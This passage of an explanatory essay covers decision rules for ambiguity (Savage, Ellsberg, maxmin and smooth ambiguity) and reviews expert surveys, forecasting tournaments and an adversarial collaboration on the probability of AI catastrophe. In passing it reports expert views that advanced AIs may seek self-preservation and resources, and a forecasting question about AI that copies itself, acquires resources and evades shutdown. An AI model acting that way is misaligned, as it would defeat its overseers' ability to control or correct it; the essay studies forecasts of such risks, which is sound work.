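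Savage proved that anyone who follows all his rules, including some technical ones, chooses as if maximising expected utility, where utility is a number for how much the person values an outcome. The proof gives exactly one probability distribution for each such person. Savage did not assume that the person started with any probabilities, or that there were past cases to count. If rationality requires following these rules, a rational person acts on a probability for everything, including events nobody has any experience of.

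### Ellsberg's urn

Daniel Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, then an analyst at RAND, described choices in which many reasonable people break these rules and want to go on breaking them. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Somebody will draw one ball at random. If *b* is the number of black balls, the bets are as follows:

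| Bet | Pays $100 if the ball is | Winning balls out of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Red | 30 |
| Black | Black | *b*, from 0 to 60 |
| Red or yellow | Red or yellow | 90 − *b*, from 30 to 90 |
| Black or yellow | Black or yellow | 60 |

Most people prefer the bet on red to the bet on black. Between the other two bets, they prefer black-or-yellow to red-or-yellow. In both cases they choose the bet whose chance of winning they know.

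No single probability fits both choices. Red is the better bet only if the chance of black is below one third. Black-or-yellow is better than red-or-yellow only if 60 is more than 90 − *b*, which requires the chance of black to be above one third. Risk aversion doesn't explain the choices either, because every bet has the same two possible results, $100 or nothing. The choices also break the sure-thing principle. The second pair of bets is the first pair with a $100 prize for yellow added to both, and under the principle that addition should not reverse anyone's preference.

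Someone who thought black and red equally likely would be indifferent between the bets in each pair and might break the tie by choosing the known chance. But in a similar problem with two urns, Ellsberg found that people would pay much less to draw from an urn of unknown composition than from one with equal numbers of each colour, so they were doing more than breaking ties. Minimax regret doesn't explain the pattern either, because both pairs of bets involve the same regrets.

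Ellsberg gathered his evidence informally, by putting the questions to colleagues under what he called "absolutely nonexperimental conditions", but later experimenters repeatedly found the same pattern. One advantage of his method was that his subjects knew the theory and had time to reconsider. The economists Paul Samuelson and Gerard Debreu followed Savage's rules. Others, including Savage himself when Ellsberg last tested him, broke the rules and stood by their choices after thinking about them.

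### Mistake or good sense

The decision theorist Howard Raiffa gave an ingenious argument that the common pattern is a mistake. Toss a fair coin before drawing the ball. On heads you choose between the bets on red and black, and on tails you choose between black-or-yellow and red-or-yellow. Someone with the common preferences plans to take red on heads and black-or-yellow on tails, and so wins with probability

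½ × 30/90 + ½ × 60/90 = ½.

Taking the opposite bet each time wins with probability

½ × *b*/90 + ½ × (90 − *b*)/90 = ½,

whatever *b* is. The person thinks one plan is better on heads and better on tails, yet both plans offer the same known chance of the same prize.

Ellsberg replied that the coin changes the problem. With the coin, a shortage of black balls hurts you on heads and helps you on tails, so the unknown proportion cancels out. It does not cancel out for someone who faces just one of the pairs. Heal and Millner, who discuss a version with two urns, grant that Raiffa's argument is forceful for urns but say that it depends on the urns' symmetry. A coin toss cannot cancel out ignorance about the chance of a war in the South China Sea in 2050. Their reply is fair, but it concedes quite a lot about the example that made the case against Savage famous.

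The choices could also come from a sensible habit misapplied in the laboratory. Elsewhere, a stranger who offers a bet on something you know little about often knows more than you do, so it is wise to decline. That reason for declining doesn't apply when the experimenter has no stake in the result.

Ellsberg's own explanation was that people consider the quality of their information as well as what it suggests. He called a situation ambiguous when the information is scanty, unreliable or conflicting, or when people's expectations differ widely. His examples included the results of research and development and the performance of a new president. Someone can weigh all the evidence, arrive at 50 percent, and still have little confidence in that estimate.

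Heal and Millner similarly object that Savage's theory treats a known frequency and an arbitrary guess alike, and so forces people to act as if they knew things they don't.

Defenders can answer that a single probability does distinguish known odds from unknown odds, through how it changes with evidence. Suppose one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportion. A person who regards every possible composition of the second urn as equally likely puts the chance of drawing red at 50 percent for both. Someone then draws a ball from each urn ten times, replacing it each time, and gets red every time. The person's probability that the next ball is red stays at 50 percent for the first urn but rises to about 92 percent for the second, because their initial beliefs already included uncertainty about the second urn's composition.

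So Heal and Millner's objection is too broad. A follower of Savage can know that one 50 percent estimate rests on weaker evidence than another, and will pay more for information about the weaker one. Savage's rules only forbid letting that difference affect a choice between the two urns when the person will learn nothing more before the draw. Whether it should affect such a choice is a disagreement about values, and neither side has an argument that the other must accept.

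### Two rules for choosing with many probabilities

Anyone who rejects single probabilities needs another way to make decisions. Most alternatives represent a person's beliefs as a set of probability distributions. For Ellsberg's urn, the set contains every distribution that gives red one third and divides the other two thirds between black and yellow.

In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler replaced the sure-thing principle with weaker rules. They proved that a person who follows those rules values each option by its lowest expected utility across the set:

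value = min over *p* in the set of E*ₚ*[utility]

For each option, the person works out the expected result under every distribution and finds the worst, then picks the option whose worst expected result is best. This rule is less pessimistic than judging each option by its worst possible outcome, which is $0 for all four of Ellsberg's bets.

Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed a smoother rule in 2005. The person gives each distribution *p* a weight μ(*p*), which is a probability about probabilities, and computes

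value = Σ μ(*p*) × Φ(E*ₚ*[utility])

If the function Φ is a straight line, the rule is the same as averaging the distributions into one. If Φ flattens out as expected utility rises, a fall in expected utility counts for more than an equal rise, and the person dislikes not knowing which distribution is right. Heal and Millner point out that as Φ becomes more curved, the rule approaches Gilboa and Schmeidler's.

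Both rules can be applied to the urn by treating dollars as utility. For the smooth rule, suppose the 60 unknown balls are either all black or all yellow, with equal weight on each, and let Φ be the square root. The bet on black then has an expected payoff of either $66.67 or $0. The square roots average (8.16 + 0)/2 = 4.08, and squaring this gives $16.67.

| Bet | Worst expectation | Smooth rule, in dollars |
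|---|---|---|
| Red | 33.33 | 33.33 |
| Black | 0 | 16.67 |
| Red or yellow | 33.33 | 62.20 |
| Black or yellow | 66.67 | 66.67 |

Both rules rank red above black and black-or-yellow above red-or-yellow, as most people do.

Ellsberg had suggested a simpler rule, which scores each option by a weighted average of its expected payoff under one's best estimate and its worst expected payoff in the set. Lempert and Collins's score for the lake town has the same form but uses regret instead of payoff.

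The two later rules can disagree. In the earlier example of a government choosing how strictly to control a hazard, one adviser might put the chances of the mild, medium and severe futures at 80, 15 and 5 percent, while another puts them at 20, 20 and 60. The smooth rule here gives the advisers equal weight and squares each expected loss before averaging, so that large losses count for more. The last column shows the square root of that average.

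| Option | Expected loss, first adviser | Expected loss, second adviser | Worst expectation | Smooth rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 11 | 68 | 68 | 48.7 |
| Moderate control | 12.75 | 35 | 35 | 26.3 |
| Strict control | 30.25 | 33 | 33 | 31.7 |

Under the worst-case rule, the government chooses strict control, which lowers the loss by 2 if the second adviser is right and raises it by 17.5 if the first is. Under the smooth rule, it chooses moderate control. The government would have to raise the losses to the eighth power, instead of squaring them, for the smooth rule to favour strict control too.

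### What it costs to give up a single probability

The smooth rule gives the more sensible answer here, but only because somebody supplied the equal weights. Two parties who can't agree on how likely each model is to be right can't agree on μ either. If they do agree on μ, they can average the two distributions into one, as Savage would. The smooth rule is therefore more useful to a single cautious person than to a group that disagrees.

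The worst-case rule doesn't weight the distributions, so the choice depends on which ones are in the set. Suppose the second adviser lowers the chance of the severe future to 50 percent and splits the rest evenly. The worst expectation becomes 31.25 for moderate control and 32.5 for strict control, and the government changes its choice. It would do so even if a hundred other advisers agreed with the first one, because their opinions would not affect the worst expectations.

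Truman Bewley's alternative, from 1986, does not favour the pessimist. It ranks one option above another only if that option has a better expected result under every distribution in the set. It cannot rank any of the government's options, because the first adviser orders them none, moderate, strict and the second orders them in reverse. Bewley added that people facing unranked options stay with what they are already doing. Two governments with the same evidence would therefore keep whatever controls they already had, even if one had none and the other had strict ones. Many governments do behave this way, but it is hard to see why a government's starting point should justify its choice.

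Sets of probabilities also behave strangely when people learn things, because new information can make them less certain. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, draws a ball from Ellsberg's urn, and hides both. The chance of heads is exactly one half. A friend who has seen both then tells you that either the coin is heads and the ball is black, or the coin is tails and the ball isn't black. The chance of heads now equals the chance of black, which is anything from 0 to two thirds. If the friend had reported the opposite, the chance of heads would have been anything from one third to 1. Either report replaces an exact probability for the coin with a wide range.

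This is called dilation. Suppose a $45 ticket pays $100 if the coin lands heads. Before the report, your expected gain is $5, so you buy it under the worst-case rule. After either report, the ticket's worst expected payoff is at most $33, so you don't buy it. Since you can foresee this, you would pay up to $5 not to hear your friend's report. If you used a single probability instead, free information would never make the expected result of your choice worse.

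More generally, a plan that looks best today may look wrong tomorrow even though nothing unexpected has happened. According to Heal and Millner, this problem is closely tied to dropping the sure-thing principle. Theorists can construct the set of probabilities to avoid it in a particular sequence of decisions, but not in every possible sequence. Defenders of Savage consider the problem a decisive reason to keep his axioms. Heal and Millner accept this drawback and argue that one should judge a system of axioms by what it implies as a whole, however appealing each axiom is alone.

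None of these rules helps someone who hasn't yet worked out what might happen. Helgeson (2018) observes in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* that the rules all start from a finished table of options, possible states of the world and consequences. In the mad cow case, drawing up that table was a large part of the difficulty.

### Where the number comes from

Under Savage's theorem, consistent choices imply a probability, however the person arrived at it. Suppose two people each draw a number from a hat and adopt it as their probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100. One draws 3 percent and the other 97 percent. If each then chooses consistently with that number, both satisfy all of Savage's rules, and no bookmaker can make a sure profit from either. An observer could work out both numbers exactly from their choices but would learn nothing about AI.

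Ramsey and his successors were therefore right that one can nearly always get a number, by asking people for it or watching what they do. Savage's critics have shown that reasonable people can decline to act on a single number if they accept some inconsistency, but not that people ought to decline. Knight's complaint, however, was about the basis for an estimate, and a theorem about consistent choice doesn't address it. To find out whether a figure reflects any evidence, one has to look at how the person reached it and how accurate similar figures have been.

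## What surveys and tournaments show about AI catastrophe estimates

Many of the best-known probabilities of AI catastrophe come from interviews and social media. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures from computer scientists ranging from below 0.01 percent (Yann LeCun) to 99.9 percent (Roman Yampolskiy). Such lists usually mix answers to different questions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites three more estimates. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, says about 50 percent but gives no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly says 70 percent within three years if nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown. Because these estimates differ in their time frames and conditions, the three might disagree more or less than their numbers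 suggest.

Surveys and forecasting tournaments at least put the same question to everyone.

### A median of 5 percent and a mean of 16

In autumn 2023 the research group AI Impacts emailed people who had published at leading AI conferences, and 2,778 of them, about 15 percent, replied. AI Impacts asked roughly half of these respondents for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and ...", without specifying a date. Kauk (2026) describes the 1,321 answers in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. The median is 5 percent, the mean 16.2 percent and the standard deviation 23 percentage points. The middle 90 percent of answers run from 0 to 70 percent.

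A bell curve with that mean and standard deviation would put about a quarter of the answers below zero, so the distribution must be lopsided. Half of the researchers answered 5 percent or less, so the other half must average between 27 and 32 percent for the overall mean to reach 16.2. The median fairly describes the typical researcher, but it would be the same if everyone in the upper half had answered 6 percent.

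The published percentiles (0, 5 and 70) are all round numbers, as one would expect when people answer quickly. Rounding can hide a change of opinion, because the median may stay at 5 percent until enough people move to the next round number. Rounding also matters a lot near zero, where someone who thinks the chance is 1 in 1,000 may write 0.

Pooling is also difficult because the survey's answers included both 0 and 100 percent, which leaves the geometric mean of odds undefined unless the analyst replaces those answers with less extreme ones. If 5 percent of respondents answered zero, replacing each zero with 1 in a billion instead of 1 in 1,000 would halve the pooled odds.

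### Superforecasters and AI specialists

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were specialists in AI and other hazards and superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting events up to about two years ahead. They argued in teams and wrote out their reasons. The institute could not wait until 2100 to pay the winners, so for distant dates it rewarded people for predicting other participants' answers. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group changed the other's views much in four months.

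The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs a standing panel. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked the panel about a catastrophe it had used in the tournament, in which AI causes the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the answers under two scenarios: a slow one, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The 2022 medians come from Hadshar and are based on forecasts from 88 superforecasters and 30 AI specialists.

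| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI specialists, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Panel experts, 2026, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Panel experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The top two rows are the best evidence that people really disagree, because both groups answered the same question with the same definitions and in the same months. Their medians for 2100 differ almost sixfold. For human extinction, which the tournament defined as a population below 5,000, the specialists' median was 3 percent and the superforecasters' was 0.38 percent, an eightfold gap.

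Differences within the groups are much larger than that. In the tournament's published data, seven people put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at exactly zero. The middle 90 percent of the remaining answers range from about 1 in a million to 37 percent.

The bottom row is a little surprising because the 2026 experts, even assuming rapid AI progress, gave a slightly lower risk by 2100 than the 2022 specialists gave without that assumption. Experts may have become less worried, but we can't tell from this comparison because the two groups have different members and 30 people is a small sample.

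A median also does not show how unsure each person is. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) splits the variation in the panel's forecasts into each expert's own uncertainty and the disagreement between experts. Each accounted for roughly half, averaged over all the panel's questions and not just those about catastrophe. Someone who relied on a single expert's range would therefore miss about half of the variation.

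### The Delphi study and its lower bar

In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then answer again. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk in three rounds in late 2025. According to MIT FutureTech, the experts divided 100 points for each risk among five levels of harm between 2025 and 2030, assuming no new safeguards. The highest level, "catastrophic", included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy.

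On average, the experts gave a 21.5 percent chance of catastrophe from AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design. The 95 percent interval, 16.9 to 26.4 percent, describes uncertainty about the panel's average, so it is much narrower than the range of the experts' answers. Eighteen of the 24 risks had estimates of at least 10 percent, and five stayed above 10 percent even in a scenario with practical safeguards.

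These estimates are much higher than the ones for 2030 in the table above, mainly because they are for a much milder event. A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, while $100 billion is about a thousandth of the world's yearly output.

The 2026 panel used a more similar threshold. Its median expert gave a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, and a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, comes by 2031. Multiplying the two gives roughly 15 percent by 2031. The Delphi experts gave higher probabilities for at least two individual risks, dangerous capabilities (21.5 percent) and competition to build AI quickly (16.6 percent), even though their threshold for deaths was 20,000 times as high. Part of the gap may come from comparing a mean with a median, and part may arise because the Delphi study also counted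 damage to institutions.

In the Delphi figures, 18 risks each have at least a 10 percent chance of turning catastrophic by 2030. Together, those chances imply that nearly two of the risks should be expected to do so, though a single disaster could account for both. Anyone who finds that total implausible has reason to doubt the individual figures too. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies, and warn that small changes to the definitions could move a risk across the 10 percent line.

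### Two camps, or one long slope

Many accounts of this debate divide experts into two camps. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for these camps by asking 111 AI experts to rate their agreement with nine statements from 1 to 5. Experts who thought that future AIs would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that people could always switch off a badly behaved AI. Those who expected advanced AIs to develop a drive for self-preservation tended to worry more about catastrophe. Field calls these outlooks "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent".

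The correlations don't prove that there are two separate groups, because they would also appear if experts were spread evenly from one extreme to the other. The two outlooks also overlap. In the same survey, 43 percent of experts agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated and 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least 20 percent must have agreed with both.

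Field also found that the least worried experts knew the least about AI safety. Of all respondents, 63 percent knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue similar sub-goals, such as acquiring resources. Learning the arguments may make people worry, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read them.

*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a Forecasting Research Institute study that recruited people because they disagreed, reports the sharpest numerical split. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 percent. The study had only 22 participants and included nobody with views in the middle. The 2022 tournament did not select people in this way. Its AI specialists' estimates of the chance of extinction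 by 2100 were spread fairly evenly, on a logarithmic scale, from about 1 in 1,000 to near certainty, apart from two much lower ones. That looks more like a continuous range of opinion than two camps, although 29 answers are too few to rule out a gap in the middle.

### Events, dates and conditions

Some of the disagreement is about when powerful AI will arrive. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, distinguish p(doom), the overall chance of extinction this century, from p(doom|TAI), the chance of extinction once AI can do every economically valuable task better than people. If only such AI could cause the catastrophe, then

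P(catastrophe) = P(such AI arrives in time) × P(catastrophe, if it arrives).

Suppose two people both think this kind of AI would carry a 10 percent risk. If one gives it a 10 percent chance of arriving in time and the other gives it 90 percent, they will report probabilities of 1 and 9 percent. This ninefold difference comes entirely from their disagreement about whether the AI will arrive in time.

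Some participants in the 2022 tournament answered a follow-up survey that separated these questions. In the survey, "AGI" meant cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labour, or that had transformed the world as much as full substitution would.

| Median chance of human extinction | Superforecasters | AI specialists | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| From AI, by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% | 9 |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
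| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |

The gap shrinks a lot but remains. Only 21 to 23 specialists answered, and the conditional questions were less strict about what counted as extinction. The estimates also depended on the definition of advanced AI. The specialists' figure for 2100 was 6 percent when the condition was AGI, but 3 percent when it was a year of economic growth above 15 percent.

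The two groups in the adversarial study gave even closer estimates for a broader event over a longer period. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, said both groups had also estimated the chance of a wider set of AI disasters over the next 1,000 years, including the loss of at least half the world's population along with a large fall in wellbeing. The concerned group estimated 40 percent and the sceptics 30 percent. So the sceptics did not think AI was safe, but a politician deciding what to do this decade may still care more about the gap between the groups' estimates of the risk by 2100.

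### Wording and answer format

In a small experiment within the AI Impacts survey, about a quarter of respondents answered a version of the question that specified "human inability to control" advanced AI as the cause of the catastrophe. Their median estimate was 10 percent, twice the median for the general question. But the narrower event can't be more probable, because every catastrophe caused by loss of control over AI is also a catastrophe caused by AI. Naming a cause probably made the event easier to imagine.

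Another quarter of the researchers were asked about only the next 100 years. Their mean estimate, which *The AI Risk Spectrum* repeats, was 14.4 percent, close to the 16.2 percent for the question with no time limit. Either the researchers expected nearly all the danger to come within a century or they mostly ignored the time limit. *The AI Risk Spectrum* calls the figure an "extinction risk", although the question also covered permanent disempowerment, which can have quite a different probability from extinction.

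Headlines about this survey often report the share of researchers who see at least a 10 percent chance of disaster. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) puts that share between 37.8 and 51.4 percent, depending on the question. The low end matches the 38 percent in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which comes from a question that assumed AI could outperform humans at all tasks. That assumption ought to raise the probability, but respondents to this question divided 100 percent among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, and that format may have lowered the figure.

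The Forecasting Research Institute found the largest effect in a public survey it ran alongside its tournament. When 912 college graduates answered in percentages, their median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 2 percent. In a follow-up, people from the same sample first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median estimate was 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower.

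The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so it can't show which mattered. People may favour numbers between 1 and 99 when asked for percentages, and a list of very rare events may push them towards very small numbers. It isn't obvious which answer they sincerely believe. An employee commenting in a personal capacity under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That seems likely, but even an effect a thousand times weaker would be a factor of 600, far more than the gap between the two groups' medians. Karger conceded in 2024 that nobody knows how to elicit forecasts of very improbable events.

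### Who answered

Only 15 percent of the researchers contacted for the 2023 survey responded, so we can infer little from it about the rest. The overall mean would have been just under 7 percent if the nonrespondents had answered and averaged 5 percent, and nearly 24 percent if they had averaged 25 percent. People who worry about AI may be more willing to fill in such a survey, but nobody has measured the size of this effect.

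Field's survey had an even lower response rate, 10 percent of the 1,090 people emailed. Most were authors from a large machine-learning conference, but most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship programme Field was affiliated with. Only about ten respondents (9 percent) were safety researchers, so the survey's comparisons between them and everyone else are fragile.

In the 2022 tournament, about 42 percent of the experts, but only 9 percent of the superforecasters, had been to a meetup of effective altruists, many of whom regard AI as one of the greatest dangers to humanity. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The specialists' 12 percent may therefore partly reflect which specialists were willing to spend months on the project. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and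 nuclear war, so some of the difference may come from how fragile people think the world is in general.

Survey estimates can depend on who chooses to take part. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard University that used nearly the same question as AI Impacts' survey of researchers. Before the event began, the audience's mean estimate was 50.5 percent, three times the researchers' mean. The audience had chosen to attend an event on the subject, but the surveys also differed in other ways. The Harvard respondents picked from ranges instead of writing a number, their question included an added remark about AI development continuing "unimpeded", and they answered after two more years of AI progress. The comparison can't show how much each difference contributed to the gap.

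### Agreement without accuracy

In November 2026, Kauk put the general AI Impacts question to 241 large language models. Their median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers ranged from 3.5 to 15.8 percent. The standard deviation was a fifth of that for the researchers' answers. More expensive models tended to give higher estimates, but newer ones did not.

The models' narrow agreement around 10 percent does not make it the best estimate in this section, because the models learned from much of the same text, which probably included the surveys. In addition, 18 percent of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk therefore doubts that the answers are independent judgments. Human experts also read one another, but this evidently has less effect on their estimates.

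The researchers' estimates differ so widely that some must be far from the truth, since no number is close to both 0 and 70 percent. The spread doesn't show which estimates are close. A survey can measure how much people disagree and how much of that disagreement comes from how the question is asked, but checking whether anyone's estimate matches the real risk requires a different kind of test.

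## Tests of whether the disagreement can be resolved

Under the Institute of Medicine committee's criteria, uncertainty is deep when research won't settle a disagreement before the decision is due. So it matters whether people who disagree about AI catastrophe can bring their estimates closer together, and how quickly. Nobody can score forecasts for 2100 yet, but researchers have had the two sides argue at length and have checked both sides' predictions for the past few years.

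### Eight weeks of argument

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one on AI risk in April and May 2023, with 22 participants. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) explains how the institute chose them.

All 11 sceptics had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1 percent in the institute's 2022 tournament, and had given good reasons. Nine were superforecasters and two were specialists. For the concerned group, the institute wanted people likely to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10 percent. It started with people suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, and then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject.

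The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The two groups argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each participant had a call with someone from the other side in which both had to summarise the other's view. The sceptics also read a series of essays arguing for concern, and most attended question sessions with AI risk experts.

"Existential catastrophe" meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy below $1 trillion a year.

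| Group | Median before | Median after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. But three of the six attributed the change to how governments and the public had reacted to GPT-4, the model OpenAI released that March, rather than to anything a sceptic had told them.

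The collaboration is fairly good evidence against what some commentators suspected after the 2022 tournament, that the superforecasters simply hadn't absorbed the arguments for concern. In a closing survey, each side listed the other's best arguments much as the other side did. The sceptics could explain why an AI might seek power, and still put the risk near 0.1 percent. Field's finding that the least worried experts knew the least about AI safety, however, supports the commentators' explanation. The institute had also picked sceptics who could defend a low estimate well, and such people may be harder to persuade than most.

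### Questions that might change minds

The participants and the institute's staff also proposed about 250 questions whose answers might change someone's estimate. The institute turned the best into 33 forecasts of about ten minutes each and four longer ones. Participants estimated the probability of a "yes", usually by 2030, and the probability of existential catastrophe if the answer was yes. The figures below are group medians, so a row may not match any one person's answers.

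| Question | Chance of yes, concerned | Chance of yes, sceptical | Catastrophe if yes, concerned | Catastrophe if yes, sceptical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown? | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
| Do at least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates? | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.1% |
| Does the median superforecaster reach 5% for extinction from AI? | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |
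| Do two major powers fight a declared war for a year? | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.2% |
| Does the world economy grow more than 15% in a year, by 2070? | 43% | 2% | 26% | 0.5% |

Rosenberg and colleagues ranked the questions by "value of information", by which they meant how far an answer would shift a belief rather than how much it would improve a decision. Among the questions due to be answered by 2030, the top question for each group was whether people it already trusts would change their minds. The concerned group would pay close attention to alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems do what people intend, but the median sceptic would ignore them completely. One sceptic explained that these researchers "seem to think very differently to me".

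Neither group's median member would change their estimate if American economic growth averaged 4 percent until 2030, or if the US government required tests of AI systems before release, even though both topics are popular.

The question about evaluators did most to narrow the gap. It named METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, then called ARC Evals. Take the pair of participants in the middle of the ranking, a sceptic at 0.2 percent and a concerned participant at 22.9 percent, who are 22.7 percentage points apart. If evaluators find the dangerous abilities, the sceptic stays at about 0.2 percent and the other goes to 30.5, so the gap widens to 30.3 points. If they don't, the concerned participant drops to 19.4 percent and the gap narrows to 19.2. Pooling the pair's odds by the geometric mean gives a 22 percent chance of a yes, so the expected gap is

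0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 = 21.6 points.

That is about 5 percent less than before, close to what Rosenberg and colleagues find with a logarithmic measure of disagreement. For this pair, the disagreement narrows only if evaluators find nothing.

How much a clean test result should reassure anyone depends on how good the tests are. Suppose there is a 25 percent chance that a new model is dangerous, and that the tests never raise a false alarm. A clean result lowers that chance to about 3 percent if the tests catch 90 percent of dangerous models, but only to about 19 percent if they catch 30 percent. A clean result is also weaker evidence about more capable models that developers build later.

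The answer to a single question could in principle have closed the whole gap. Suppose one person puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 percent and another at 40 percent, but both would say 90 percent if AI transforms the economy by 2030 and less than 1 percent if it doesn't. They disagree only about the economy, and in 2030 they will find out who was right. None of the institute's 37 questions worked like this for the typical pair. On average, 15 would narrow that pair's gap, 15 would widen it, and 7 would make practically no difference.

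An answer to the question about economic growth could widen the gap between the two groups, although the question looked ideal because their forecasts of growth above 15 percent didn't overlap at all. Of the 22 participants, 10 said that such growth would raise the risk of catastrophe, 8 said it would lower it, and 4 said it would do neither. Some thought it would show that people can control very powerful AI, and others thought it would show that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous.

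The 5 percent figure depends on people predicting their own reactions, which they may do badly. In response to a quick question, the median concerned participant said their estimate of catastrophe would rise to 37 percent if AI killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. On a longer version of the question, after about an hour's thought, the median was 17 percent. Concerned participants also often expected particular new policies to make little difference to their estimates, yet a few lowered theirs substantially when politicians began to take an interest. Over the two months of the project, the gap between the groups' medians shrank by a fifth, roughly four times the reduction expected from the best question by 2030.

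### What the two sides disagree about

Both groups expect powerful AI. The median sceptic gave a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI will outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant kinds of mental work, and the median concerned participant gave 88 percent. They disagree about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median answer was the year 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics expected some important tasks to need people for a long time, robotics to lag behind, and businesses to adopt new technology slowly.

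These forecasts reflect different ideas about what counts as good evidence. The sceptics tended to start from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the fact that more intelligent species, such as humans, have often wiped out others.

The sceptics also thought that extinction would require many things to go wrong, while the concerned group thought that survival would require many things to go right. If an outcome requires ten independent steps, each with an 80 percent chance, it has only about an 11 percent chance of happening. The estimated probability of extinction therefore depends heavily on which outcome a forecaster treats as requiring many steps, and there is no agreed way to choose.

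Argument barely moved either side in the 2022 tournament, even though participants had incentives to be persuasive. Karger and colleagues write that this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence as Bayes' rule requires, but less so if they were looking to confirm what they already believed and had little fear that an accuracy score would embarrass them. In support, they report that the participants who believed most strongly in AI risk gave extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones, and overestimated how worried other participants were.

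Extreme forecasts for distant dates are weak support, because anyone who expects AI to become dangerous in the 2040s should give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. Misjudging everyone else's views is harder to explain innocently.

Adversarial collaborations in other fields seem to do somewhat better at shifting beliefs. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34 percent of scholars who had taken part in one said that beliefs had shifted, 24 percent said they hadn't, and 41 percent said it was complicated. Some credited joint studies that showed when each side's intuition held. The participants in the AI project had no comparable experiment to run.

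### How the near-term forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened in AI. MATH, MMLU and QuALITY are standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
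|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by much more. Multiplying each group's probabilities for the four outcomes makes the outcomes about 65 times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. That overstates the experts' lead, because all four outcomes largely reflect unexpectedly fast progress in language models. If they count as one surprise, the ratio is nearer 3 to 1.

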